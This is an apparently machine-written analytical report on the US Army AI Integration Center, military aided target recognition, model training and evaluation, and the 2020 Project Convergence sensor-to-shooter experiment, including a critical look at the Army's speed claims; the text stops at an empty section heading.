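# The US Army AI Integration Center's work on aided target recognition and battlefield data

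## What AI2C is and what it does for the Army

The Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, or AI2C, is a U.S. Army organization at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Army created it in 2018 as the Army AI Task Force to find uses for machine learning across the service, build early versions of the software, and train soldiers and civilians to build more. Its first projects included software for recognizing military vehicles in images, maintaining helicopters, and assigning officers to posts. Targeting has always been one part of its work, and much of the public material about the center concerns the other parts.

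### From task force to center

The Task Force grew out of a larger reorganization. In June 2018 Mark Esper, then Secretary of the Army, signed *Establishment of United States Army Futures Command* (2018), the order that created a single headquarters for designing the future force. Army Futures Command (AFC) took over research, analysis and concept-writing bodies from two older commands. That August the Army's chief information officer, Lt. Gen. Bruce Crawford, told a conference that the Army might create an AI task force within 90 days. Crawford linked the task force to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon was setting up to serve all the armed forces, according to AFCEA's *Army Considering Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. Esper signed the directive establishing the Task Force on October 2, 2018, Inside Defense reported.

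Slides that Matty (2020) presented two years later list six duties for the Task Force: identify machine learning projects already under way, work out how to extend them to the whole Army, review policies that held up deployment, establish a test bed, plan for talent, and support the joint center's national projects. Most of this is coordination. The list does not include weapons, which became part of the Task Force's work through the first projects it chose.

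The Task Force's operational staff moved into Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center, where engineers had been putting cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) on robots for years. Sheftick (2019), in *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, quotes Col. Douglas Matty, the deputy director, as saying of this advantage, "We're not starting from zero." The Task Force could assemble a sensor package for recognizing vehicles without solving the underlying engineering problems again. The Army also already had ties to the university through its own research laboratory.

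Access to outside talent mattered too. Breaking Defense reported that Gen. John Murray, AFC's commander, meant to use the university as a hub for reaching academia and civilian industry. Five university employees staffed an "AI Hub" for that purpose, and by October 2019 nine universities had formal agreements with the Task Force. Park (2021), in *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications*, gives another reason: the city's robotics start-ups, some of which grew out of research the Defense Department paid for. Park was an Army captain at the center, and the article partly promotes Pittsburgh, but the point about start-ups fits what the Task Force's contracting staff were doing in 2019.

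Accounts differ on when the organization began. The Army issued the directive creating it in October 2018 and held the activation ceremony at Carnegie Mellon on February 1, 2019. *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (Maderer, 2019) announced the ceremony, and some later writers treat its date as the organization's start.

Its first four lines of work, which the Task Force called "thrusts," came from the Secretary's directive. Matty described them in September 2019 in Fox News' *Warrior Maven Interview*:

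- **Talent management:** software to help the Army place its people.
- **Predictive maintenance:** forecasting when equipment will need repair, beginning with the H-60 Black Hawk helicopter.
- **Long-range precision fires:** getting useful information out of drone and commercial satellite imagery faster, in support of long-range artillery and missiles.
- **Next Generation Combat Vehicle:** sensors and software to recognize threats from a new family of crewed and robotic vehicles.

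Targeting falls under the last two, though the labels do not always make this obvious. Matty's 2020 slides list the work on long-range fires under "Intelligence Support." A Task Force description reprinted by The Sociable explicitly includes AI-driven targeting under the same heading. Maderer's announcement, however, listed the initial priorities as maintenance and logistics, situational awareness, and disaster relief. The university may have preferred the gentler list, or the priorities may still have been changing in early 2019. Either way, the Task Force's own later accounts are the better guide to what its staff worked on.

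The Task Force became AI2C sometime between late October 2020, when Matty's slides still used "Task Force," and October 12, 2021, when Park's article called the organization AI2C and gave "Task Force" as its former name.

### Adviser, workshop and school

Under AFC, the center's main customers were the cross-functional teams. Each team brought together the requirements writers, engineers and buyers for one area of equipment so that they would work jointly instead of passing papers between offices. The Army had started the teams as a pilot in October 2017, and the order that created AFC made all eight permanent. *Army Multi-Domain Intelligence* (2020), a statement of research priorities from the Army's intelligence staff, lists them: Long Range Precision Fires; Next Generation Combat Vehicle; Future Vertical Lift; Network; Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing; Air and Missile Defense;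 Soldier Lethality; and Synthetic Training Environment.

AI2C advised these teams on which technologies might close a gap in their plans, and drew up roadmaps for closing it. In the September 2019 interview, Matty spoke of supporting two of the eight teams. Sheftick reported a few weeks later that all eight had visited Pittsburgh, though a visit does not show that a project followed. Some consultations did lead to projects. Park describes one that went from concept to working system in 10 months, in time for the first Project Convergence, the Army's 2020 experiment in linking sensors to weapons. Park does not name the team or give any measure of how well the system performed.

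The second part of AI2C's job was building prototypes. At a Pittsburgh symposium in April 2022, Lt. Gen. James Richardson, then AFC's acting commander, described pilots, prototypes and the delivery of integrated systems as the center's constant end goal, according to the U.S. Army's *AUSA-Pittsburgh hosts Artificial Intelligence Symposium featuring AI2C, industry* (2022). For a prototype to become equipment that units use, an Army program office has to adopt it, pay for it and maintain it, and AFC had to coordinate all such matters with the Army's civilian acquisition chief. A successful AI2C demonstration is therefore poor evidence that soldiers later used the system.

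Unusually, soldiers at the center write some of the software themselves. In 2019 Maj. Kevin Goulding, who had a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon, was building machine learning models and writing the code for a tool to help managers match officers to posts. He told Sheftick that this was "not making new math"; the work often meant adapting algorithms that others had developed. The soldier-developers also work in the field. A photograph in the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) shows AI2C soldiers and a cavalry squadron flying test drones and troubleshooting software at an exercise in Germany in March 2024.

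The Task Force planned for a staff of about 16 and at first had half that number, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems*. In October 2019, five officers and two other Army employees worked in its Pittsburgh office. The organization was too small to build a targeting system alone and relied on the university, contractors and other Army laboratories. That reliance is the main reason credit for particular systems is hard to assign.

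Training is the best documented of the three roles. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020) announced that the first class of "AI Scholars," 20 officers and 5 Army civilians, was due to begin a two-year master's program in data science or data engineering in August 2020. Shorter courses served technicians and senior leaders. At the 2022 symposium, the Army gave ten soldiers its first personnel codes for AI skills, which identified them as data analysts, data engineers or AI technicians. Without these codes, the Army had no easy way to find the people it had educated.

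Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley directed the Task Force from September 2018, according to Government Executive's *Brigadier General Matt Easley*, while Matty ran the Pittsburgh office as deputy. Matty later became director of AI2C, the title GovCIO Media's *Army Focusing AI Deployment Around Leadership, Culture of Trust* gives him.

### Where AI2C stands in late 2026

In late 2025 the Army absorbed AFC, the command that AI2C belonged to, into a new headquarters, the U.S. Army Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), which is responsible for training and doctrine as well as modernization. In February 2026 T2COM activated a subordinate headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, with more than 25,000 people, according to *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*, a report from DVIDS, the military's media service. Futures and Concepts Command now does much of AFC's former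 work.

AI2C's place in the new structure is not public, or at least not easy to find. In May 2026, the U.S. Army's web page for Futures and Concepts Command listed the Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), the Army's main research and engineering organization; a medical research command; an analysis center; the Joint Modernization Command; a reserve innovation command; and nine Future Capability Directorates, which now handle concepts, requirements and experiments for particular functions. The page did not list AI2C. Borgeson's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026) describes who planned and ran the Army's big experiment of July 2026, and does not mention AI2C either. Some of the Army's most visible AI work belongs to a different organization. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, the director of the Command and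 Control Future Capability Directorate speaks for the effort to bring AI into commanders' decisions.

None of this shows that the Army closed the center, since a small office could sit inside DEVCOM or one of the directorates without being listed on a headquarters web page. As late as August 2025, FedTech (2025) reported that Joseph Welch, deputy to AFC's commander, expected AI2C and its sister organization, the Army Software Factory, to spread a general understanding of AI through the ranks. But the sources found for this report do not give AI2C's current parent, its current head or any mission statement issued since the merger, and the public description of its role dates from the AFC years.

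### What aided target recognition means

Aided target recognition is software that marks and labels possible military targets in sensor data for a person to judge. For example, if a drone's camera picks up a vehicle at a tree line, the software draws a box around it and attaches a label, perhaps "tracked vehicle," often with a score for how well the image matches. An analyst treats the box as a suggestion about where to look, then decides whether the vehicle is a tank or something else, such as a bulldozer.

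In automatic target recognition, the software makes the identification itself. When the same camera records the same vehicle, the software's label goes straight onto a shared map, or directs a second sensor to the spot, before anyone has checked it. The process need not involve a weapon, but other people and machines may now treat the vehicle as a tank because the software classified it as one.

Recommending a weapon is a separate function from recognizing a target. It begins after someone has accepted that the vehicle is a target. The software then works out which available units could engage it and proposes one. Because the software doesn't check the identification, it can work correctly and still propose an attack on a bulldozer that was mistaken for a target. The Army's 2020 intelligence priorities list target recognition under sensors and "automated effects recommendations" under analysis.

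An autonomous weapon goes further than any of these. Once a person activates it, the weapon can select and attack the vehicle at the tree line with no further human decision about that vehicle.

One recognition model could serve in all four arrangements, so "aided" describes what people do around the software. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal whether anyone checks its output. To know which function a system performed, one has to know who looked at the label and what could happen before they did. The Army's terms don't settle this either. The combat vehicle project is "AI-aided threat recognition" in Matty's interview and "Automated Threat Recognition" in the 2020 slides, while Sheftick writes of "automated recognition," meaning a computer's ability to identify military vehicles and systems in images. These differences in wording should not be read as a change of policy.

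### Organizations often confused with AI2C

Several other organizations work on AI for sensors and targeting, and news accounts run them together with AI2C.

- **The C5ISR Center** is DEVCOM's engineering center for communications, intelligence and surveillance equipment, and its recent projects include AI-enabled sensors for finding mines, as described in GovConWire's *5 Army AI Initiatives Transforming Soldier Safety, Training, Cyber Defense & Acquisition* (2026).
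- **The Army Research Laboratory** is DEVCOM's research laboratory, and it dealt with the Task Force as a partner and not as a parent.
- **Project Maven** began as a Defense Department program to apply AI to intelligence, especially drone video, and its name survives in the Maven Smart System, which AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) counts among the Army's major AI programs.
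- **Project Linchpin** is an Army acquisition program, begun under the office that buys intelligence and electronic warfare equipment, to provide a shared pipeline for building, testing and delivering AI models.

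## How battlefield data becomes a recognition model

Engineers build a recognition model in a cycle. They collect images, label the objects in them, train software on the labelled images, test it on different ones, and install it on or near a sensor. What the sensor then records can help train the next version. AI2C's best public example of the early steps is Aided Threat Recognition from Mobile Cooperative and Autonomous Sensors (ATR-MCAS), a project from its Task Force days. The project aimed to have a networked team of air and ground vehicles search an area and report what was there.

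### Collecting and labelling images

From January 13 to 17, 2020, staff from the Task Force and Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center recorded images for ATR-MCAS at Fort Hunter Liggett, an Army training site in California. *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield*, an Army news story, describes the next step as labeling the images by object type so that the model could learn to identify the same or similar objects (Ferraris, 2020). Lt. Col. Chris Lowrance, who led the Task Force's work on autonomous systems, said that more "good, realistic data" would make such systems more effective. The story does not give the number of images or the vehicles in them, so it is hard to judge how varied the collection was.

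A detector finds and names objects in an image, so a label for it usually consists of a box around the object and a name. Even drawing the box takes some judgment. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from a group of European research institutes and defense companies, compared detectors on new military images. They report that some correct detections scored badly because the human-drawn box included a vehicle's gun barrel and the software's box did not. Whether that should count as an error depends on what the detector is for.

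Military images are also scarce. MS COCO, a standard civilian collection for training detectors, has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. The military collection that Liezenga and colleagues used had 3,316 frames with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles. Those frames came from only 80 videos, and neighboring frames of a video tend to look alike, so the collection was less varied than 3,316 unrelated images would be.

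### Training a detector and testing it

During training, the detector predicts boxes and names for the objects in each image. An algorithm compares these predictions with the human labels and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error, so nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like. The test then has to use images that were not in the training data, since a model can do well on familiar images just because it has been fitted to them.

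The test should measure different things for different jobs, and the Task Force's second recognition project had a rather different job from ATR-MCAS. In October 2019 the Task Force's director, Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley, described software for searching surveillance images from many sources, not only from a single vehicle's sensors. Breaking Defense reported that a user would supply pictures of a forested area and ask for every tank in them, and the software would highlight the tanks and send the results to people to act on.

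Two measures matter most for such a search. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets. Take an invented example: the software searches 10,000 image tiles, small squares cut from larger pictures, and 50 of them contain a tank. With 90% recall, it flags 45 of those 50 tiles and misses five. Suppose it also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one in every hundred tiles without a tank. There are 9,950 such tiles, so it produces about 100 false alerts. The analyst receives about 145 alerts, of which 45 are real:

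precision = 45 / (45 + 100) ≈ 31%

If the false-alarm rate triples to 3%, false alerts rise to about 300 and precision falls to about 13%. Recall is still 90%, so a report that gave only recall would show no change. Precision also falls when tanks are rarer. With the original error rates but only five tanks in the 10,000 tiles, roughly one alert in 23 would be real. Engineers can increase precision by raising the score required for an alert, but the software will then usually miss more tanks.

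Simple accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.5% of the tiles. High accuracy figures in target recognition research should therefore be judged by the test that produced them. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) adapted an open model that handles text and images to name vehicles in radar images. They trained it on 3,112 images and tested it on 2,778, covering ten vehicle types and one geometric test object. The best saved version named 98% correctly, and the five versions saved after the first pass through the data averaged about 96%.

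This was an easy test in several ways. Every picture had a target in the middle, so the result does not measure false alarms on empty ground. The pictures came from a collection that U.S. government laboratories made in 1995 and 1996. For each vehicle type, the same individual vehicle appeared in both the training and the test pictures, and the radar's angle differed by only two degrees between them. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a version chosen for its high test score often does not perform as well on new data. They also suspect that the model learned something other than the vehicles, possibly a compression pattern, because most of its errors involved two vehicle types whose image files came from a different conversion program.

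### From a score to an operational effect

Even a reliable score does not show a commander what will improve. Three Army captains, two of them data scientists at AI2C and one an instructor at West Point, made this argument about helicopter maintenance in *Commoditizing AI/ML Models* (Fairfield, Hyde and McCormick, 2024). They drew on Griffin Analytics, an AI2C application that predicts when helicopter parts will fail. Its developers could easily add new prediction models, but at first they did not know how good the models had to be.

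A model that predicts part failures with 90% sensitivity, or recall, can still leave a unit with fewer than 90% of its helicopters ready to fly. If the model predicts failures only one operating hour ahead, its warnings are almost useless, especially when the spare part is not on hand. West Point cadets and faculty therefore built a simulation that estimates readiness for different combinations of sensitivity and warning time, given the size of a fleet and how often its parts fail. A unit at 80% readiness that wanted 90% could use the simulation to find the sensitivity and warning time the model would need, and the Army could write those requirements into a contract. The published results use notional data, so they illustrate the method but do not show that Griffin raised readiness.

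The simulation also left out false alarms. It measured a model's quality only by sensitivity and warning time, so a model that predicted every part would fail tomorrow would have perfect sensitivity. Fairfield and colleagues say that later versions must account for inventory, budgets and storage, where the effects of false alarms would show up.

The same argument applies to the tank search. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to check an alert (again an invented figure), the first set of 145 alerts takes about 72 minutes, and the set with tripled false alarms takes nearly three hours. Checking all 10,000 tiles at that rate would take 83 hours. Software with 13% precision could therefore still help an analyst who has an afternoon and judges the alerts well, but it could be useless to a unit that must decide within minutes. In both cases, the software misses five tanks.

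The Task Force planned to try its image-search software in the field. An Army acquisition office had agreed to take on the software, the first time such an office had adopted the Task Force's technology. Easley expected a demonstration at Defender 20, a 2020 exercise in Europe that was to involve 20,000 U.S. troops. Because of the pandemic, the Army stopped moving people and equipment from the United States to Europe on March 13, 2020, and canceled four linked exercises, according to the U.S. Army's *DEFENDER-Europe 20 modified in size and scope*. No public account of the software's trial appears to exist. The trial may have been scaled down, moved, or canceled, and it is unclear what the acquisition office did with the software afterwards.

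### Why models fail on unfamiliar scenes

A model learns the patterns that accompany a label in its training images, and some of those patterns come from the setting rather than the vehicle. A detector trained on tanks in dry grassland may do worse in snow, where the background and contrast are different. Rain blurs edges, camouflage changes the outline and texture that the model relies on, and a distant vehicle occupies fewer pixels. A thermal camera records heat, so paint and markings that helped in ordinary photographs may disappear. The software still produces a score in all these cases, and the score can be high even when the answer is wrong.

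Two recent studies give some idea of how large the loss is, but neither they nor the radar study tested an AI2C system or camouflage.

Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military images that the developers could not have used for training. The images were filmed from the ground at a snowy site in Norway and from the air at a milder, sometimes rainy site in France, with trees hiding some of the vehicles. The study's main measure, average precision, combines precision and recall over the range of possible alert settings, and counts a detection only if the software's box sufficiently overlaps the one a person drew. When a 50% overlap was enough, the best detector scored 29.3% overall and 18.7% on the aerial images. Under a stricter overlap rule, no detector reached 10% on objects seen from the air that were no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

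Extra training on civilian drone images of Chinese cities raised that detector's score on the aerial images to 25.8% but lowered its score on the ground images from 29.7% to 21.9%, so the extra data helped only on the images it resembled. The researchers' conclusion that training on military images is still crucial is plausible, but they used their military images only for testing, so the study does not measure how much such training would help. The study also cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place, because all the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway. The task was also simpler than target recognition usually is, because the detectors had only to find "vehicles", not to tell a tank from a car.

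Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory tried a different approach, in which a detector finds anything that might be a vehicle and a general-purpose model that handles images and text then names it without special training for the task. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) compared 13 such models, including GPT-4o, on photographs of eight types of military vehicle. When given a list of possible names and prompted to reason from the vehicle's features, GPT-4o was right about 74% of the time at 1,000 meters and 73% at 2,000, but only 36% at 3,000 to 5,000 meters. The approach also improved recognition less on thermal images than on ordinary ones. In simulated rain, GPT-4o misidentified a tank as a boat, and its explanation mentioned the surrounding water.

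The exact figures deserve little weight. When the models had to name vehicles without a list, all 13 scored almost exactly six points higher on synthetic desert images than on road images, and almost exactly three points lower once the researchers added rain to the desert. There is no obvious reason why models of such different strength would change by nearly the same amount. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. Lower scores at long range are still to be expected, because images of distant vehicles contain less detail.

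### Running the model near the sensor

A trained model can run in a distant data center or on the vehicle that carries the camera. Running it on the vehicle, which is called edge computing, saves bandwidth because a drone can report where it sees tanks instead of sending all its video. ATR-MCAS was meant to work this way. Its vehicles would identify and locate objects, send the basic facts over a mobile network, and place the objects on a shared map. A software agent would then process the map and recommend, for example, which threats needed attention first. Any mistake in the detectors' labels would carry over into that ranking.

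FedScoop's *The Army working on a battlefield AI 'teammate' for soldiers* describes a system in which a tank driver could set a laptop to show only enemy tanks, while another soldier watched live video with the recognized objects highlighted. Lowrance said people would keep full control over how they responded. The article called the system "far from deployment" and said its algorithms were still learning from test data.

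Edge computing limits the size of a recognition model to what the computer on a vehicle can run, and larger detectors generally did better in the European comparison. Ranasinghe and colleagues consider their large models hard to use in real time because they are slow, and suggest using them to train smaller ones. If a vehicle sends only reports, a tank that the software misses will not appear in them, and nobody can use the mistake for retraining unless someone saves the original image.

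ATR-MCAS seems to have continued as research. HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks government spending, summarizes the Army's 2024 budget request in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, which mentions target recognition with "multiple cooperative autonomous sensors (MCAS)." A companion page, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies*, describes a related project to combine optical, thermal and electromagnetic sensing during reconnaissance. The 2026 request still included applied research, managed by AI2C, on teams of air and ground sensors. HigherGov puts the whole budget line, which also pays for maintenance and personnel research, at $13.7 million, down from $23.7 million in 2024. None of these pages reports that a unit received the system.

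The Army's more recent work on recognition from small drones is done by another organization, the C5ISR Center, which has worked with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on it since 2019. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a demonstration during Project Convergence Capstone 5 at Fort Irwin, California. A drone launched itself, flew to an area, searched it and sent back detected targets without further human action. The results appeared on software that soldiers already carried. One squad leader called it "a game changer" and liked the idea of choosing which target to nominate for engagement. The article gives neither recall nor precision, and the program's leader said that aided target recognition had "not yet been fielded."

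### Returning data and sharing models

Retraining depends on getting new images back, labelling them, and checking that the next model improves on the last. Projects that each build their own storage and tools for this repeat much of the same work. The Task Force addressed this with Coeus, a shared platform where Army developers could find data, algorithms and tools. Matty's 2020 slides show the intended path from raw sensor data, through storage and cleaning, to a trained model and then an application that informs a decision. Easley told Inside Defense that Army developers would be able to host their projects and train models in a cloud environment.

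Design work was under way by December 2019, when *High-Tech, Low Drag* (Campbell, 2019) profiled 1st Lt. Rachael Rhee, the lead designer of the platform's interface. In mid-2020 the Pittsburgh company VISIMO won a $912,000 contract to build a prototype within twelve months with the Task Force and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, according to VISIMO. A basic version was working five months after the team began coding in August 2020. Breaking Defense's *Army Builds AI Development Toolkit For All Domain Ops* reported that in May 2021 about half a dozen organizations were evaluating it and the Task Force was about to test it on Twitter posts about COVID-19. The article does not name Coeus, but the contractor, university and purpose it describes all match.

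That test could show whether the platform worked for handling data, but it had no bearing on recognizing tanks. The Task Force expected much wider use over the next year, but it is unclear from public accounts whether that happened or what became of the platform. The 2026 budget summary mentions earlier AI2C research on a cloud-based "AI Development Environment," which may have continued the idea under another name.

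Project Linchpin, the Army's acquisition program for AI models, overlaps with much of this work. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Army conceived it in 2022 to bring in models from both government and industry. *Project Linchpin*, a set of slides by Patel and Anderson, two of the program's managers, describes the full cycle: stored data, labelling, training, checks on performance and for tampering, deployment, and feedback from users and sensors. A partnership with the Pentagon's AI office had already produced more than a million labels. The slides list AI2C among the organizations that supplied staff, along with the Army Research Laboratory, the C5ISR Center and others. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025) still listed AI2C as a partner. Neither source specifies what AI2C's staff did there, so AI2C can be credited with taking part in Linchpin but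 not with any particular model that came out of it.

Earlier projects had mostly put off monitoring models after release. At the Association of the United States Army's annual meeting in October 2024, Brig. Gen. Ed Barker, who led the office responsible for Linchpin, described an environment where the Army could test models against trusted data, notice when their performance drifted, and send corrected versions to users. Luckenbaugh (2025), in *Army Building Ecosystem to Train, Verify AI Models*, gives target recognition for the XM30, a new infantry fighting vehicle, as one possible use. The Army planned to formally establish and fund the program in 2026.

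By October 2025 the Army had changed its plan and intended to bring Linchpin under its next-generation network, according to *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025). In the same article, Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, Barker's successor, said Linchpin would probably get a new name. He did not expect the Army to give up the capability. Col. Chris Anderson, who co-wrote the Linchpin slides, has since become project manager for data and AI in the office that buys command-and-control systems, according to a later U.S. Army report. At least part of the work has probably moved there too, but whether AI2C's staff moved with it is not public.

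## How recognition was linked to weapons in Army experiments

Before 2020, the Army relied on people to turn a recognized target into an order to fire. Separate specialists analyzed each kind of satellite data, another group matched targets with weapons, and operators worked out by telephone who would fire. Project Convergence began as an attempt to automate most of this work.

The first experiment ran at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona from August 11 to September 18, 2020, and the Army staged demonstrations for visitors on September 21 and 23. The scenario was a land invasion in 2035. The experiment brought together 34 experimental technologies from many parts of the Army, which is one reason later accounts often credit the wrong organization.

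### From satellite image to fire order

In one engagement on September 23, satellites in low Earth orbit took images of the range. The images went to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, where the Army had a stand-in for TITAN, a ground station it was still developing. Software named Prometheus combined the incoming data and identified a target, which appeared on the Tactical Assault Kit, a digital map of friendly and enemy forces. A second program, FIRESTORM, recommended a prototype long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons and the other threats. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away. According to C4ISRNET (2020), the steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

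FIRESTORM came from DEVCOM's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. Engineers there had worked on it for a couple of years before Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, learned of it in July 2019. He found scientists and money to prepare it for Yuma. The origin of Prometheus is harder to establish. The Army received a first version in 2019. Suits (2020), in *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities*, reports that the cross-functional team for navigation and timing and the Army's Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Task Force evaluated it at Yuma, but does not name the developer.

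No account credits the AI Task Force with either program, but Breaking Defense's *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* (August 2020) listed it among several groups working closely with the navigation and timing team on the satellite technology. The same article describes an earlier live-fire test in Germany in which Prometheus found the targets and a different program, SHOT, matched them with weapons. The Army could therefore replace the software that recommended weapons without replacing the software that recognized targets.

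Federal News Network and Stars and Stripes both merged the two functions, crediting FIRESTORM with identifying targets. Ketula Patel, the Armaments Center's FIRESTORM program manager, described a narrower role, telling the U.S. Army's news service that it takes in data from other systems and relays information to the best shooter. Suits's description of Prometheus also fits this separation of functions.

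### What the AI Task Force demonstrated

The Task Force contributed a team of air and ground sensors that used machine learning to detect and track targets. Lacdan (2020), in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, described the plan shortly before the demonstrations. Thermal and ordinary cameras would locate targets through dense terrain and report them to the Tactical Assault Kit. In 2020 the vehicles would follow waypoints set by people; the Task Force hoped that in 2021 they would search an area cooperatively. The plan closely matches ATR-MCAS, the Task Force's project for networked scouting vehicles, though Lacdan does not use that name.

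Lt. Col. Chris Lowrance, who led the work, said the aim was to "pinpoint the enemy ahead of the troops." His remarks and Lacdan's article describe intentions. The Army later confirmed that the Task Force took part, but did not publish how many targets the sensor team found or missed.

Several other recognition systems at Yuma are easy to confuse with the Task Force's. A Gray Eagle drone carried Dead Center, which ran on board and identified threats without sending raw data to a command post. The same drone carried Project Maven software with overlapping abilities, so that the Army could compare the two. In the final phase of the scenario, operators and a small drone used another program to find armored vehicles. Defense One's *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020) calls this program Aided Target Recognition Software, or AiDTR, but does not name its developer.

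Carnegie Mellon's involvement also makes it harder to tell which work was the Task Force's. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* reports that university staff sat beside Army personnel to get the drones, network and weapons working together, and that the university had won a five-year Army research contract that spring. The Task Force had its offices at Carnegie Mellon, but work by the university's engineers was not necessarily a Task Force product.

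### The claim of 20 minutes to 20 seconds

The experiment is best known for the Army's claim that it cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET defined this as the time between a sensor collecting data and someone ordering a weapon to engage. The figure therefore excludes the shell's flight and any check on what it hit. Officials said the time also depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays the data passed through.

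The 20-second result had been set as a goal beforehand. On September 10 Gen. John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said the teams would try to see and hit a target in under 20 seconds, and that the whole demonstration had to take less than that to succeed. Taken literally, this was physically impossible for the cannon shot. A shell that covers 40 kilometers in 20 seconds must average two kilometers per second, about twice the speed at which a howitzer shell leaves the barrel. Either Murray was speaking loosely, or the Army settled on the narrower definition later.

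The published figures also differ. The Army's news service gave 32 seconds for FIRESTORM, down from almost 20 minutes, and AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* repeated that number the following year. Defense One reported a fall from 15 minutes to less than one. Stars and Stripes described a run on September 21 in which the whole process, including the commander's decision and firing the cannon, took less than a minute. These figures imply improvements ranging from 15-fold to 60-fold. Some of the difference probably comes from timing different parts of the process, but the accounts don't give enough detail to be sure.

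The 20-minute baseline is even less clear. None of these accounts explains which units took that long, against what targets, or whether the Army ever tested the old and new methods side by side.

Army officials made the 20-second figure public. The Army Test and Evaluation Command took part in the exercise, but the public accounts do not include its timings, the number of runs or the slowest run. Ashley Roque of Janes, who watched the demonstration, found the chain of events hard to follow at times. Roque (2020) noted a series of misfires and wrote that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its objective. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) describes the sequence as "supposedly accomplished within 20 seconds."

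The Army documented its measurements better in 2021. That April, an official described staff using stopwatches to time data as it moved between points, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Artillery's AI Gets Live-Fire Exercises In Europe, Pacific* (2021). *Rigorous data collection and analysis underpins Army modernization progress* (Thompson, 2021) reports that nearly 300 people worked on data collection and analysis at that autumn's Project Convergence. However, they came from Army organizations, and their work cannot confirm a figure from 2020.

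Conditions at Yuma favored a fast result. The targets were mock-ups on the Army's own range. Software engineers rewrote code on site throughout the exercise, and Coffman said moving data from satellites to weapons had taken "weeks of hard coding." Soldiers were not due to try FIRESTORM until 2021. Even with this preparation, some links were still manual. Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'* reported that a soldier had to correct coordinates by hand because the satellite terminal and the artillery's fire-control software used different formats.

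Prometheus's accuracy was also still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. That would surely take longer than 20 seconds, so the headline figure probably describes engagements without this check. The figure is believable for a good run with a system that engineers had prepared for the occasion, but it is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary unit would get from an unexpected sighting to a justified order.

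Besides speed, the Army expected FIRESTORM to help choose the best weapon, not just any available one. Patel told AFCEA that this benefit was also crucial, but she had no figures for it yet. Her team planned simulations for fiscal year 2022.

### Missed targets and brittle recognition

Reporters at Yuma saw several targets still standing after the Army had fired. Army leaders explained two of the misses in a follow-up story by C4ISRNET (2020). In one, a drone lost its network connection when it was supposed to guide another drone's glide bomb. In the other, a cannon shell landed beside the target and failed to explode. Neither failure came from the recognition software. Murray said the misses didn't really matter because the purpose was to see, decide and act faster, which was a reasonable argument given that purpose. But hitting a mock-up whose position the organizers already knew would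 not have shown that recognition worked well either.

The network was a bigger problem for the Army's purpose, because every later step depended on it. Coffman said the Army had built a network for the event, pushed it to its limits and learned that it was "not going to be sufficient to scale" (Lacdan, 2020, *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*). Connections between aircraft worked well, as did those between ground systems, but linking ground to air was difficult. Coffman hoped recognition software would reduce the load on the network by sending something more like a tweet than a video.

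Coffman was blunter about the recognition itself, saying, "Aided target recognition, it's brittle." He wanted more training data and better performance while moving over rough ground. AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future* gives the phrase as "air defense artillery target recognition," apparently because someone misheard "aided" or expanded an abbreviation wrongly. Someone who read only that article would think the weakness was in air defense.

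The remark is more telling because the Army had used more than 3.5 million pictures of friendly and opposing vehicles to prepare for the exercise, over ten times as many as in MS COCO, the standard civilian collection. Murray said that every added image makes an algorithm better, but that depends on how varied the images are. The Army did not publish how varied its collection was, nor any recall or precision figures that would show how brittle the software was.

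Gen. Joseph Martin, the Army's vice chief of staff, saw the September 21 demonstration and praised FIRESTORM lavishly, but he told Stars and Stripes that the technology was not yet mature enough to start building a program around.

### The experiments from 2021 to 2025

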